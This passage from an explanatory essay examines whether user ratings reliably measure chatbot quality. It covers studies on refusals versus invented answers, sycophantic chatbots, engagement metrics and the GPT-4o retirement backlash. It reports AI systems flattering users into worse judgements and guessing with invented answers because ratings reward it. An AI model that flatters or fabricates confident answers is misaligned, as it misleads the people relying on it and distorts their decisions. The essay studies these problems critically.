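The way an answer appears on screen can change how accurate people think it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare anonymous models. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually, the way a model writes. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of its votes, excluding ties, when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. A developer who compared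 stored short answers with newly written long ones would therefore be measuring the effect of how the answers appeared as well as people's preference for length.

### Declining to answer

People may also notice that an answer is doubtful and still prefer it to no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, the system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. Half of its remaining answers were correct and half were invented. The reasons it gave for declining were too little information or conflicting information, so the experiment did not test refusals on safety grounds.

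The table shows approximate average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 3.8 |
| Invented answer | 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, when the system declined twice | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a reason, when it declined four times | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |

Participants rated the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so many of them suspected something was wrong. They still gave the invented answers a satisfaction score of 3.0, well above the best refusal. A developer who used these scores to decide when a model should say "I don't know" would conclude that it never should, even when its answer is certain to be wrong, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to always guess instead.

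The developer might reach a different conclusion by asking users about the whole system. Participants rated it at the end on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and these ratings didn't differ detectably between the groups. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who preferred the system that always answered. They were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones, so a developer who personalised the model by letting it guess more for them would expose the people most likely to believe its mistakes to more of them.

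When the system sometimes declined to answer, participants didn't consider its remaining answers more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgement. But caution wasn't a sign of good judgement in this experiment, because the system declined as often in place of correct answers as in place of invented ones, so half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. People might come to trust a system that declined mainly when it would have been wrong, especially if they had relied on its answers for a while. The participants also faced no consequences for believing an invented answer.

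There is less evidence about hedging. In the same experiment, people were more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident, but correct answers also seemed more confident than invented ones, so accuracy may explain some of this link. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model and less likely to rely on it, which is a good result if the model is unsure. A better test of whether ratings reward false confidence would be to show people the same right and wrong answers in confident and hesitant wording, and check whether confidence raises ratings of wrong answers as much as right ones.

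### Liking an answer now and later

People can enjoy flattery even as it affects their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers higher, by about 9% according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

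In another of the experiments, sycophantic answers had much the same effect on people's judgement whether their style was warm or neutral. A user who turns down a chatbot's warmth may therefore still get answers that wrongly take their side.

Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. Other people had judged the user to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the 800 real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

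*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. Conversations that could distort users' judgement or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower where users seemed to have acted on what the model wrote and regretted it. Users mostly rate an answer before they have had time to act on it, so a developer who trains on those ratings may miss the regret. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that training on PRISM ratings amplified flattery.

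People can also tire of flattery without being harmed by it. Everyone TechRadar interviewed who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period eventually found its validation artificial or hollow, and one of them toned down its personality settings. They were a handful of people the writer had sought out because they enjoyed the encouragement, but their accounts fit Piper's guess.

Continued use isn't a reliable measure of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm. But a company that counts visits would treat the heaviest users as its most satisfied customers. Lower use is ambiguous too. ChatGPT reportedly lost daily users because its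 router sent more questions to slower, more capable models.

A company also has commercial reasons to care about usage. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### When the default shapes what people like

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model flattered people less, and some users felt they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI quickly made GPT-4o available again to paying users, and people protested again when it moved to retire the model in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that people's attachment to particular AI models seems "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.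 In an interview quoted by Windows Central, Altman described users who asked for the "yes man" back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

These users may have always wanted a supportive chatbot, or come to want one after months with GPT-4o. The protests can't show which, and people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to join them. The search engine experiment is better evidence that people can come to like what they use. After Google users were paid to try Bing for two weeks, a third of them chose to stay with it.

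If a default changes people's tastes, survey results can partly reflect whichever default the company chose first. Suppose the eleven users start with a default of 9, and using it moves each person's ideal a quarter of the way towards 9. The median ideal rises from 4 to 5.25, and the company makes that the new default. If users return to their original tastes before each new default shifts them in the same way, the medians in the next two surveys are about 4.3 and 4.1, close to the original 4. If the change in taste is permanent, the median stays at 5.25 however often the company repeats the survey. A company that started with a default of 3 would have settled at 3.75 instead, even though both companies measured their own users' median correctly.

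Collecting ratings later helps when people like an answer at first and regret it afterwards, but it also gives them more time to get used to the default. Assigning defaults at random and having users try the alternatives, as in the proposed test of answer length, would reduce this problem.

### What could overrule a rating

A defender of ratings can reply that a company that overrules the ratings needs another standard. Otherwise, it is replacing its users' taste with its own, even though the users are the ones who have to read the answers.

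Companies could instead give more weight to what users think later. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. This still leaves the judgement to users, but someone who is unhappy after a month may not know which of several hundred answers caused this. The approach works better for a setting such as answer length, because a company can give each group of users a different setting for a month and then compare how satisfied the groups are.

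Researchers can also measure outcomes. Friedman and colleagues tested whether people noticed wrong answers when the answers varied in length, Cheng and colleagues measured whether people were willing to repair a friendship, and OpenAI and MIT studied people's wellbeing, including whether they felt less lonely after a month. Someone still has to decide which outcomes matter. A person who asks for a recipe may only want dinner, so a test of how much they learned about cooking would favour answers that are too long for them.

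Expert panels can catch problems that users' ratings miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did in April. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. But some of the testers had worried more about the model's tone and style than about flattery, and Altman had also called the version that OpenAI restored too sycophantic.

Elhassan and colleagues tried a more formal correction. They reversed a clinician's vote whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the ranking of models. Several of the more conservative models moved up. This method uses raters' own more detailed judgements to correct their choices, but it doesn't correct errors they didn't notice.

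When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI had not tested the update against that standard before release, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Answer length is harder to judge, because no rule can establish that a user who wants a 7 ought to want a 4. If an answer is accurate and leaves out nothing important, the best judges of its length are probably users who have used more than one setting for a while.
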